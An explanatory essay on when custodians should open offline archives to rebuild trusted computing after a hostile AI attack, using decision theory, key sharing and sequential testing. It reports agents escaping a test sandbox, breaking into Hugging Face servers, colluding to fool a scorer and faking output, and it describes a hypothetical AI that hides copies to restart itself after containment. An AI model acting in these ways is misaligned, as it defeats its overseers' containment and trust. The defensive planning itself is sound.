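# Deciding When to Open Offline Archives for Rebuilding Computing After an AI Attack

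## What a recovery archive is and why opening one needs a rule

A recovery archive is an offline store of software, hardware and instructions from which people could rebuild computers they can trust. It is for one kind of emergency, in which a hostile AI system has broken into the computers that a region or country depends on and nobody can be sure which machines still do what their owners intend. The contents must be known-good, meaning that people checked and sealed them before the compromise and kept a record that lets others confirm nothing has changed since. A group of custodians holds the keys, or the authority, to open it. Their decision is hard because the attacker may still be active when they make it, and may benefit if they open the archive.

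As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known archive of exactly this kind. The nearest comparison is the Arctic World Archive, a store of digital records in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in Norway. According to the World Economic Forum's *This secret vault stores humanity's most valuable knowledge* (2019), it holds the open-source software from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. The archive shows that people can put a very large body of source code underground and leave it there, but it is meant for survivors of a global catastrophe, who would not face an opponent.

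### What the archive would hold

With no existing archive to copy, the list of contents has to come from working backwards from the job. A team that starts with nothing it trusts would need roughly the following:

- Source code, the human-readable form of programs, for an operating system, for basic networking and encryption, and for whatever runs the local waterworks or telephone exchange.
- Compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run. A tampered compiler can slip a hidden entrance into every program it translates, including the next compiler, while the source code stays spotless. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the trick in 1984. At least one compiler should therefore be small enough for people to check by hand and then use to build the others.
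- Firmware, the low-level software inside disks, network cards and circuit boards. It runs before the operating system starts, and it survives when someone wipes the disk.
- Simple computers, ideally of a design that a few engineers can understand whole, with no wireless parts.
- Test equipment that shows what a chip or a cable is doing without relying on the computer's own account of itself.
- Instructions on paper, along with a printed list of fingerprints: short numbers computed from each file, which come out different if anyone alters the file.

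The archive needs the paper and the spare machines because data can outlast the equipment that reads it. The essay *A tape I cannot read* describes the rescue of an old operating system from a magnetic tape. Only two blocks had read errors, but the job still required a working nine-track drive, custom software to read the magnetic signal, people who knew the tape formats of the 1970s, and an emulator to run the result. If an archive held only disks, its custodians would have to find a disk drive elsewhere, and after an AI attack they could not trust the first one they found.

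### Why ordinary backups may not be enough

Most organisations keep backups, which are the right remedy after a fire or a failed disk but work less well against an attacker who is still in the system. Choosing a safe backup requires knowing when the attack began. If the intruder arrived in May and the alarm came in July, the June backup may contain the intruder. Restoring a backup also restores the old weaknesses, so the attacker can get in the same way again. The files must also be restored onto a machine, and that machine's firmware may be compromised too.

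A common rule of thumb for backups, called 3-2-1, calls for three copies on two kinds of media, with one copy kept elsewhere. Digitalisation World's *Stopping AI agents from running riot* argues that the rule fails when a compromised agent inside the network can still reach the supposedly offline copy. This is industry opinion rather than research, but the point needs little evidence, because a copy that an agent can reach through the network is not offline.

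Security practitioners mostly prefer rebuilding a machine to cleaning it after a deep break-in. *Rebuild from known-good inputs*, a web tutorial for people who run servers, gives the usual reason: removing the visible backdoor does not prove that the machine is clean, so every input to the new machine must come from somewhere the attacker could not touch. For one hacked server that is easy, and the tutorial uses a fresh system image from the hosting provider. After the kind of AI attack considered here, the provider may be compromised too. A recovery archive is meant to provide clean inputs when no outside supplier can be trusted.

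### Where the opening falls in an emergency

Work on AI emergencies divides them into steps, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists in an order close to the standard US guidance on computer incidents. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, and verification is confirming that the alarm is real. Containment stops the AI system from acting freely by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centres, networks and power. Neutralization removes the threat. Recovery then repairs the damage from both the attack and the containment, and the damage from containment may be worse. Opening an archive is part of recovery, so in theory the custodians vote after the other four steps are complete.

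In practice they might have two and a half. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before neutralization is complete would return the danger to nearly its original level. In Gruetzemacher's example, a contained AI system might earlier have split a copy of itself across household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the restrictions are lifting, the program restarts the system. The example is worrying for custodians because the announced opening of an archive is the kind of news such a program would look for.

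Gruetzemacher argues, however, that recovery can begin with containment alone, though the work will be harder than after neutralization. Replacing the network and computing equipment entirely would give nearly complete confidence that the threat is gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. An archive makes a modest version of that replacement possible. Its machines could start work while the old ones stay contained, provided that the two sets have no contact, including through the old network, since that would relax containment.

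The same framework sorts incidents into three classes by how drastic the containment has to be. In Class 0, the measures stay within a single facility. Class 1 brings real restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or cutting networks into segments. Class 2 means widespread emergency shutdown, including of power, with catastrophic side effects that the authorities accept in order to prevent something worse. An opening rule should not be based on these classes (for example, "open in Class 2"), because they measure how drastic the response is, not whether anyone can still build a trustworthy computer. A Class 2 shutdown could leave millions of sound machines switched off, while a little-noticed Class 0 incident could, in principle, corrupt a compiler that everybody uses.

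Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope and lists this as a limitation of the framework, but these are the steps an opening rule depends on most. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. Custodians also cannot assume that the attacker will be contained. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly enough. Cutting grid power might not stop the system anyway, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid. A rule that assumes the attacker has been contained may therefore never apply.

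### The July 2026 break-in

The closest real event is still far from this scenario. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test of how well they could break into software. Some of the usual safeguards were off, and the test environment was meant to be closed except for a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its production servers.

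OpenAI's technical report later said that the agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines. An outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents in separate enclosures used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

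Hugging Face could still trust most of what it had. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models, verified that its software supply chain was clean, and rebuilt the affected machines. It used an AI model on its own equipment to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours. Its surviving systems were enough for the recovery, so there was no need to open a recovery archive. The case resembles an illustration of Class 0 that Gruetzemacher had published in May, in which an agent in one data centre exploits unknown flaws and does real damage before its operators terminate it.

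Some of the details should still worry a custodian. The attack on Hugging Face ran until 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until the 20th. In an earlier clean-up, OpenAI took a compromised package server offline on 5 July and revoked credentials. It resumed testing on the 7th, but by the 8th agents were getting out through a different flaw. On 19 July, agents running another model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Agents had also replaced a trusted software image in a cache with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran the substitute, but a machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received it, and a restoration can go wrong in the same way.

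The July agents also were not trying very hard to mislead people. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked command output, but the fakes they saw were obvious tests, made as part of the effort to fool the scorer. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. So the case is weak evidence of how well investigators would do against an AI system that was trying hard to deceive them.

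### The parts of an opening rule

An opening rule is the text that tells custodians when they may open the archive. It needs a trigger condition, which states what somebody must show first, and a standard of evidence, which sets how sure the custodians must be and what evidence counts. The standard should give particular weight to out-of-band evidence, which reaches the custodians without passing through the systems under suspicion. The rule also needs a quorum, the number of custodians who must approve, and a default for when they cannot meet by a set time. Under a default-open rule the archive then opens anyway, and under a default-closed rule it stays shut.

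The easiest part of the rule to forget is the default, which is what happens when nobody gives an order. Gruetzemacher raises a similar problem in a footnote about emergency shutdowns, saying there may have to be a protocol that goes ahead without orders if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. If the rule doesn't set a default, the archive stays locked, whether or not anybody chose that.

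Custodians can make two kinds of error. A premature opening happens when surviving systems would have sufficed, or while the attacker can still exploit the opening. It can expose the clean copy to the attacker. A missed opening happens when people need the archive but custodians open it too late or not at all, which can leave a region without computers it can trust. A stricter rule generally makes premature openings less likely and missed openings more likely.

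The two errors can also overlap, which makes the rule difficult to draft. If the need is real but the attacker has only been contained, not neutralized, opening may be premature and waiting may be a missed opening. Custodians can't solve this by choosing a different date, but changing how they open the archive can help. For instance, they could open it in a sealed room with no outside connection, so that an attacker who is still active has little to exploit.

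A quorum can rely on signed paperwork, or mathematics can enforce it. K-of-n key sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a secret key into n shares so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing. In a 2-of-3 scheme whose secret is the number 5, for example, the secret can be the starting height of a straight line that climbs by 3 with each step to the right. The three custodians each get one height, which is 8 after one step, 11 after two and 14 after three. Any two of them can redraw the line and follow it back to 5. A line through the 8 alone could start at any height, so a custodian who holds only that share learns nothing. Real schemes make this strictly true by using very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. For a quorum of four, the line becomes a curve that takes four points to determine.

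Key sharing controls who can open an archive but doesn't help them decide whether they should. It also protects only encrypted files, so spare computers need physical locks. Because a key of realistic length is too long to combine by hand, the custodians need a computer to combine their shares. That computer should be known to be uncompromised and kept outside the part of the archive that the key unlocks.

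In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, ten regional sites hold identical contents, and each has seven custodians. The trigger condition might be that engineers in the region have tried and failed to produce a single computer whose software matches a record from before the attack. The standard of evidence might require two teams with separate equipment to report the same failure in person. The quorum could be four of the seven custodians, and the site would stay shut if four could not assemble within fourteen days.

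Any four of a site's seven custodians can open its archive, so there are 35 different groups that could do it. The site can lose three custodians and still open the archive, but it cannot lose a fourth. If each site may act alone, an attacker who wants any one archive open can try to deceive four people at whichever of the ten sites is weakest. A region that needs its archive, however, may have only its own seven custodians within reach.

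## What is lost by opening too early or too late

When custodians open an archive, they use up some of what made it worth keeping. They could reasonably open on thin evidence if they could restore all of it within a month, but should wait for a very serious need if they could restore none of it. In practice they can restore part of it, and how much differs considerably between the data, the machines and the people. Waiting also does harm, which mostly grows with time.

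### What an opening uses up

Secrecy is the one thing that can't be recovered after an archive is opened. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier concludes that basing security on secrecy is bad design because a lost secret stays lost. Most of an archive's source code would be open-source, so a hostile AI could have studied it long before the emergency. But the attacker probably doesn't know which versions the custodians chose or how they set them up. Once it learns that, it can look for flaws in exactly those programs. Exposing passwords and encryption keys would be worse, but there is little need to store them, since the rebuilding team can generate new ones after the opening.

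Once somebody connects a clean computer to a network the attacker can reach, it can no longer be trusted to be clean, and cleaning it again may be hard. The network equipment maker Cisco (2026) warned in April that attackers had left an implant in some of its firewalls that survived the upgrade meant to shut them out. Ordinary restart commands do not clear it. Cisco recommends reinstalling the device's software from a clean copy and then replacing every password, certificate and key on it. A company can do that if it knows what the implant looks like and has a safe source for the copy. Even reinstalling isn't always enough. Barracuda Networks told customers to replace every compromised email gateway, whatever patches they had installed, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway* (2023). After an AI attack, custodians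 would rarely know what they were looking for, so it is safest to assume that any exposed machine cannot be made clean again.

That policy depletes a small stock of computers. Suppose each of the ten sites holds 30 simple computers, and a first attempt at rebuilding exposes 12 of them before anyone notices that the attacker is still active. Eighteen remain for the second attempt, and if that exposes another 12, six remain for the third. Nobody can replace them quickly, because chip factories run on computers that may be compromised. The other nine sites could send some of theirs, but they would have to open to do it. A team that connects only two computers at a time at first would lose far fewer in each failure, so it could make many more attempts.

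Custodians are safest when nobody knows who they are, but four people who travel to a vault and unlock it are hard to hide. Cryptographers have the same problem with groups of computers that jointly hold a secret. *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* explains that a machine stops being anonymous once it sends a message, and an attacker watching the network can then target it. *YOSO* (short for "you only speak once"), by Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, avoids this by having each machine act once and pass its information to a new, hidden group, so an attacker gains nothing by targeting the old one.

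Custodians could copy the idea by handing over to seven new people after each opening, but this would be difficult. The old shares still recover the old key, so the outgoing custodians must destroy them, and nobody can prove that they kept no copies. *Towards Practical Committee Sizes in YOSO MPC* (Kędzior, Mielniczuk and Venturi, 2026) reports that earlier schemes of this kind often needed committees of thousands. That figure comes from open networks rather than small groups of vetted people, but a small region still may not have seven more people with the right skills whom an attacker couldn't guess.

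People who hold valuable keys get attacked. Fortune (2025) reported the kidnapping of a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, whom French commandos freed after two days. It also cited a running list of physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners, with 18 in 2023, 24 in 2024 and eight in January 2025. Custodians could lose their anonymity even if the archive is never opened. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) describes how a compromise of French tax records gave criminals more people to target. With a quorum of four out of seven, though, a kidnapper would need four custodians either to open the archive or to keep it shut.

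A premature opening may also make people slower to believe the next alarm. The evidence comes from natural hazards and is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004, and found that expected deaths from tornadoes were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. In an experiment reported in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024), 2,000 people in the United Kingdom decided over ten rounds how much to pay for protection against an extreme season. After a warning in the last round, people whose forecasts had produced many false alarms offered 305 points out of 500, compared with 330 for people with accurate forecasts. The drop was small, but false alarms in the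 first three rounds mattered about as much as recent ones.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found them still largely willing to follow such alerts.

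All of these people were deciding whether to protect themselves, which is a much smaller step than opening an archive. Custodians are also few and trained, and they would want to know why the last opening went wrong, which should help. Research generally suggests that people keep responding after false alarms if they understand the basis for the warning, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026). In a 2025 response, New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) likewise recommends explaining clearly why a false alarm occurred. So one premature opening, honestly explained, would probably do little damage to belief in later warnings, though a string of them would do more. But the attacker can learn from a public explanation which evidence convinced the custodians, so the custodians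 may have to keep the full account among themselves.

### Is an archive good for only one opening?

Despite losses like these, custodians don't have to save an archive's data for the worst case, because it can be used more than once. A rebuilding team can copy a disc, check the copy against the printed fingerprints and put the original back. In the ten-site example, the other nine vaults are still shut, with clean machines and custodians whom nobody has seen. People can also restock a vault, as depositors have done at the seed vault on Svalbard.

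The argument is stronger when all ten sites hold the same thing. Schneier's *The Keys to the Sydney Subway* describes the theft of keys that could each start every train in the metropolitan area. Identical archives have a similar weakness. If an attacker finds a flaw in one site's copy of the operating system, the other nine have it too, and nobody can patch a sealed copy without unsealing it.

How exposed the ten sites are depends on what the attacker wants. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) mentions two versions of a game about taking over a system of several computers. In one, the attacker must compromise all of them, and in the other a single one is enough. Likewise, an attacker who wants to destroy every copy of the archive has to reach all ten vaults, while one who only wants to know what the copies contain needs to reach just one.

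Varying the contents between sites would limit the damage. Five sites could hold one operating system and compiler, and five could hold another, so that one opening exposes at most half of the sites. This would double the checking needed before anyone seals the vaults, and engineers from different sites would find it harder to help one another. The builders could also publish the contents from the start and let outsiders look for flaws before the sealing. An opening would then reveal very little, but a hostile AI could read the published version too and might have years to study it.

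### What delay costs

Opening an archive too late, or not at all, leaves people without whatever it would have restored. A hospital may cope with paper records for some days, and a waterworks may run by hand for longer, but at some point supplies or staff run out. The loss is greater after that, because people have to rebuild the service as well as its computers. A fourteen-day deadline for opening an archive should therefore be based on an estimate of how long local services can last, which will differ by region.

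Skills disappear more slowly, but they are harder to replace. Paper instructions are only useful to readers who can follow them. The engineers who could start a bare machine, or connect calls without the usual software, may fall ill, leave the region or take other work when there is no system left to run. The rescue of the 1970s tape depended on people who still knew its formats. Custodians who wait too long may open an archive that nobody can use.

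An attacker can also use the delay to make itself harder to remove. For example, Cisco published fixes for its firewalls in September 2025, but attackers who had broken in before a customer installed them could leave the implant behind. Cisco did not warn about this until April 2026, so some owners may have spent about seven months trusting equipment they thought they had repaired. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, says the malware lets attackers return to a device without exploiting the original flaw again. In a wider attack, each week of waiting could leave the rebuilding team fewer surviving machines to reuse and give the attacker time to look for the vaults and the custodians.

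Missed openings can also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* notes that missed volcanic eruptions can severely damage trust in institutions. In the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, people whose forecasts had missed many extreme seasons later spent more on protection even when there was no warning (202 points against 170). If custodians react in the same way, a missed opening in one region could make custodians elsewhere too quick to open their archives.

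### A model of when to use something perishable

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, offer a way to weigh using a resource now against keeping it. They wrote their model for attackers. Somebody knows of a flaw in an enemy's computers and must decide when to exploit it. Using the flaw may reveal it, but if the attacker waits, the enemy may find and fix it anyway. Custodians are defenders, but they face a similar choice, and the model's three main terms carry over:

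- The stakes are what the owner would gain by using the resource in the current period. The owner knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource still works next period if the owner uses it now. For an archive, it becomes the chance that the archive is still useful after an opening.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that the resource still works next period if the owner does not use it. For an archive, it becomes the chance that the archive is still useful after a period left shut.

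"Stealth" is an odd word for this, because custodians could open an archive publicly and still have high stealth if the archive remained useful afterwards.

Low stealth and high persistence both favour patience. Axelrod and Iliev's example of impatience is China's halt of rare-earth exports in September 2010, during a dispute over a trawler captain whom Japan had detained. China controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev judged that China could no longer use the same threat and should have saved it for a bigger dispute. But China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, to considerable effect, so the threat seems to have survived its first use better than they expected. Custodians will probably find stealth just as hard to estimate.

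Suppose a die sets the stakes each period, from 1 for a minor need to 6 for a desperate one. The discount factor is 0.9, so a benefit next period counts for 0.9 of the same benefit now. Persistence is also 0.9. Axelrod and Iliev use the same die and discount factor, but the other figures here are illustrative. The custodians choose a threshold and open the archive whenever the roll is at least that high. Let p be the chance of such a roll, G the average of the rolls that qualify, and V the total value the custodians can expect from the archive under their rule.

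With chance p they open, gain G on average, and still have a useful archive with chance S. Otherwise they gain nothing this period and still have a useful archive with chance P. So

V = p(G + 0.9SV) + (1 − p)(0.9PV)

and solving for V gives

V = pG / [(1 − 0.9P) + 0.9p(P − S)]

Take a threshold of 4 with stealth at 0.2. Half of all rolls qualify, and their average is 5, so the top line is 2.5. The bottom line is 0.19 + 0.315, or 0.505. The value is 2.5 / 0.505, which is 4.95. The other thresholds work the same way:

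| Open on a roll of | p | G | Value if S = 0.2 | Value if S = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | 1 | 3.5 | 4.27 | 12.50 |
| 2 or higher | 5/6 | 4 | 4.66 | **12.58** |
| 3 or higher | 2/3 | 4.5 | 4.92 | 12.00 |
| 4 or higher | 1/2 | 5 | **4.95** | 10.64 |
| 5 or higher | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 | 8.33 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 3.39 | 4.88 |

Custodians should open the archive when the stakes exceed the future value they can expect to lose by opening it, which is 0.9(P − S)V. If an opening usually ruins the archive (stealth S = 0.2), the best rule is to wait for stakes of 4 or higher, and the expected loss at that threshold is about 3.1. The expected loss is only about 1.1 when the archive usually survives (S = 0.8), so the best threshold drops to 2.

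Both results are near-ties. With low stealth, opening at 3 instead of 4 reduces the archive's value by less than 1%, whereas raising stealth from 0.2 to 0.8 makes it about two and a half times as valuable. On these figures, custodians would do better to spend their time making an opening survivable, for instance with varied contents and a sealed room, than fine-tuning the threshold.

The best rule also depends on the other assumptions. If persistence falls to 0.5, perhaps because an entrenched attacker is closing in on the vaults, the best rule with stealth at 0.2 is to open on a roll of 2 or higher. If persistence is back at 0.9 and the six faces of the die stand for stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which is closer to how disasters vary, the best rule is to wait for stakes of 16 or 32.

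### What the model leaves out

Each roll is independent of the last, so a need that the custodians ignore is gone by the next period, but real outages continue. With stealth at 0.2, the best rule ignores a 3 because opening loses 3.1. If the same outage would last for two periods, though, opening saves 3 now and 2.7 later, and waiting looks like a mistake. This rough correction shows that the model understates the harm from delay. Axelrod and Iliev leave out this kind of dependence but say it would be appropriate to consider over very short intervals, which probably include an emergency.

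In the model, stealth is also the same whatever the die shows. In an AI attack, the attacker is likely to be most active in the worst emergencies, so an opening would be most likely to ruin the archive just when people needed it most. A premature opening might also make a real emergency worse. In the example, the worst it can do is waste the archive, because the die has no negative faces.

The most serious omission is an attacker that chooses when custodians open the archive. Suppose a hostile AI can make every low roll look like a 4. Custodians who follow the best rule for low stealth will then open the archive in every period, and its value will drop from 4.95 to 4.27, the same as if they opened on any roll. If the attacker also ruins the archive at each opening, stealth is zero and the value is 3.5, the average of a single roll. Publishing the threshold would help the attacker by revealing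 how bad a fake emergency has to look. Custodians therefore also need a standard for how sure they must be that the emergency is real.

Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that a contest between two sides needs a fuller game-theoretic treatment. One family of models starts from FlipIt, which *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) describes as a game where attacker and defender fight for control of a system while knowing little about each other's moves. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* assumes that the defender gets no feedback about the attacker, who can often watch the defender before acting. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* adds that an attacker can move at any time, while defenders have to fit their moves into a working day. Custodians who must travel to a meeting are slower still. FlipIt is an imperfect guide to archives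 because its defender can take back a seized computer, but custodians cannot take back what an attacker has learned from an opening.

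## How sure to be before opening

Custodians can rarely be certain that their region needs its archive, and if they wait for certainty they will probably open it too late. They therefore have to decide how probable the need must be before they open it. That threshold depends mostly on how the harm of opening the archive unnecessarily compares with the harm of opening it too late.

### The threshold

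Let E be the harm from opening an archive that isn't needed, and M the harm from keeping a needed one shut. Custodians have to measure both in the same unit, though E includes losses such as exposed machines and M includes losses such as a failing waterworks. Let p be the probability that the compromise is real, meaning bad enough for the region to need the archive.

If the custodians open, they make an error only when the compromise is not real, so opening costs (1 − p)E on average. If they stay shut, they make an error only when it is real, so staying shut costs pM. Opening is the better choice when

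pM > (1 − p)E

Adding pE to both sides gives p(E + M) > E, so the custodians should open when

p > E / (E + M)

Suppose E is 10 and M is 90. (These and the other figures for archives below are illustrative.) The threshold is then 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. At a probability of 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8 from opening and 0.2 × 90 = 18 from staying shut. At 5%, it is 9.5 from opening and only 4.5 from staying shut.

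Custodians who always opened when exactly 10% sure would be wrong nine times out of ten, but those nine unneeded openings would add up to a loss of 90, the same as one missed opening.

The legal scholar John Kaplan used the same formula in 1968 to work out how sure jurors should be before they convict, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* explains. Forecasters often write it differently. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) divides the cost of protecting against ice by the loss from ice without protection. The two versions agree if M is a net figure. An opening uses up machines and secrecy even when the region needs it, so if a needed opening means a loss of 10 and staying shut would mean a loss of 100, M is the difference, 90. Both versions then give a threshold of 10%. If an active attacker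 would probably spoil the opening, reducing M to 30, the threshold would rise to 10/40, or 25%.

The formula minimises the average loss, but custodians may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) shows that they can then use the same formula with the losses from only the worst cases. If both E and M were ten times as large in those cases, the threshold would still be 10%. If only M were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to 10/910, or about 1%.

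### Why a good alarm may not be enough

Suppose an instrument raises an alarm in 99% of months with a real compromise and in 1% of months without one. Before any alarm, the custodians put the chance of a real compromise in a given month at 1 in 1,000. If the alarm then sounds, the chance of a real compromise rises to about 9%, not the 99% that many people would expect.

To see why, imagine 100,000 such months. The compromise is real in 100 of them, and the alarm sounds in 99 of those. There is no compromise in the other 99,900, but the alarm still sounds in 1% of them, or 999. So only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, which is 9.0%. This is just under the threshold, so custodians with no other evidence should keep the archive shut.

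The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare an event was to begin with. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to software that watches computers for intruders. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the software caught all 20, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make about a third of its alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, about 98% would be false. The same arithmetic applies to current detectors, though they have changed a great deal since 2000.

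Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate, and the same is true in the archive example. Perfect detection would raise the probability that an alarm is real only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. Custodians who can pay for only one improvement should reduce false alarms, although a rate measured in peacetime is a poor guide to how many false alarms an attacker could deliberately cause.

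An alarm that raises the probability of compromise to only 9% is still useful, because that is 90 times the probability before the alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring them makes a detection system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting instead. Custodians can also wait, if they use the time to run another test.

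### Whether to wait for one more test

Suppose the evidence so far puts the probability at 20%. Opening now costs 8 on average, as above. The custodians could instead run a test that detects 90% of real compromises and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases, and open only if the result is positive. Waiting for the result adds a delay cost, D, if the compromise is real. The average cost of testing has three parts:

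- The compromise is not real but the test gives a false alarm, so they open for nothing: 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8.
- The compromise is real but the test misses it, so they stay shut: 0.2 × 0.1 × 90 = 1.8.
- The compromise is real and the test detects it, so they open, but late: 0.2 × 0.9 × D = 0.18D.

Delay adds no separate harm when the test misses a real compromise, because M already covers the harm from staying shut. The total harm from testing is 2.6 + 0.18D, where D is the harm from delay. If D is 5, the total is 2.6 + 0.9 = 3.5, which is less than half the 8 from opening now. If D is 35, the total is 2.6 + 6.3 = 8.9, and the custodians should open at once. The two choices are equally harmful when 2.6 + 0.18D = 8, so D = 5.4 / 0.18 = 30.

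A test is only worth running if its result could change the decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains how doctors can work out whether it could. If tuberculosis is very unlikely, its probability stays below the threshold for treatment even after a positive result, and if it is very likely, its probability stays above the threshold even after a negative one.

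The same limits exist for an archive, and delay brings them closer together. At probability p, the test above has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 9p + 0.9Dp. This equals the expected loss from opening now, 10(1 − p), at the upper limit, p = 10 / (20 + D). It equals the expected loss from staying shut, 90p, at the lower limit, p = 1 / (82 − 0.9D).

| Delay cost | Stay shut below | Open now above |
|---|---|---|
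| 0 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 40% |
| 35 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 80 | 10% | 10% |

The custodians should test when the probability is between the two limits. An alarm that leaves it at 9% is too weak to justify opening but is a very good reason to test. If the loss from delay is 5, the average loss is about 2.1 with testing, compared with 8.1 for staying shut. If the loss from delay is 80, the two limits meet and the custodians are back to the simple 10% rule.

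The loss from delay also changes during an emergency. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, criticise warning systems that use a fixed threshold. At each step, their method compares the expected loss from closing a bridge now with the expected loss from keeping it open and collecting more data, and recalculates the threshold. The result depends on the losses they assume, as it would for an archive. If the loss from waiting for a test is 5 in the first week and 35 in the third, when the hospital's fuel is running out, a probability of 20% justifies another test in the first week and opening in the third, even if the custodians have no new evidence.

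### When to stop testing

If more than one test is available, the custodians need a rule for when to stop testing. The statistician Abraham Wald published one in 1945, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The rule compares two explanations of the evidence by keeping a running score of how much better one fits than the other.

For example, engineers might pick surviving computers at random and compare their software with a record from before the attack. Suppose half of the machines would fail the comparison if the compromise is real, and a tenth would fail because of ordinary faults if it isn't. A failure is then five times as likely if the compromise is real (0.5 / 0.1), and a pass is 0.56 times as likely (0.5 / 0.9). The engineers start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 5 for each failure and by 0.56 for each pass.

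Let a be the chance they will accept of declaring a compromise that is not real, and b the chance they will accept of missing one that is. Wald's approximate rule is to

- stop and conclude that the compromise is real if the score reaches (1 − b) / a,
- stop and conclude that it is not real if the score falls to b / (1 − a), and
- test another machine if the score is in between.

With a and b both at 1%, the limits are 99 and 1/99. Three failures in a row bring the score to 125, so the engineers can stop after three machines. If every machine passes, they can stop after eight. A failure, a pass and two more failures give a score of 69, so they would have to keep testing.

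Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. This helps in an emergency, when each observation takes time. But the proof assumes that one of the two explanations is correct. If the attacker had tampered more sparingly, so that only a fifth of machines failed, the score would usually drift down and the engineers would mistakenly conclude that nothing was wrong.

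If the chance of compromise was 1 in 1,000 at the start, a score of 99 raises it to 9%, as the alarm did, not to 99%. Reaching the 10% threshold takes a score of 111.

Wald's original limits are based on error rates, not on the harm from waiting. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes a version in which the decision maker pays for information, acting at once when the probability is very high or very low and gathering evidence when it is in between. If information is too expensive, the best choice is to act immediately on the initial belief. The limits stay the same because money already spent on evidence can't be recovered. Custodians who face a deadline and increasing harm from delay should instead bring the limits closer together as time passes.

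### When nobody can undo the choice

Economists argue that waiting before an irreversible step has value because it allows a later decision with better information. They call this option value, and comparing the average costs and benefits of acting now leaves it out. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in 1974 about developing wild land, since a developer who waits can still build next year but can't restore the land after building. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made it in 1994 about firms that invest in factories.

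Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. In simple cases, option value is the average result of choosing after learning more, minus the best average result of choosing now. In the archive example, leaving aside delay, the average loss is 8 from choosing now and 2.6 from choosing after the test. The option value is the difference, 5.4, which a loss of 30 from delay outweighs.

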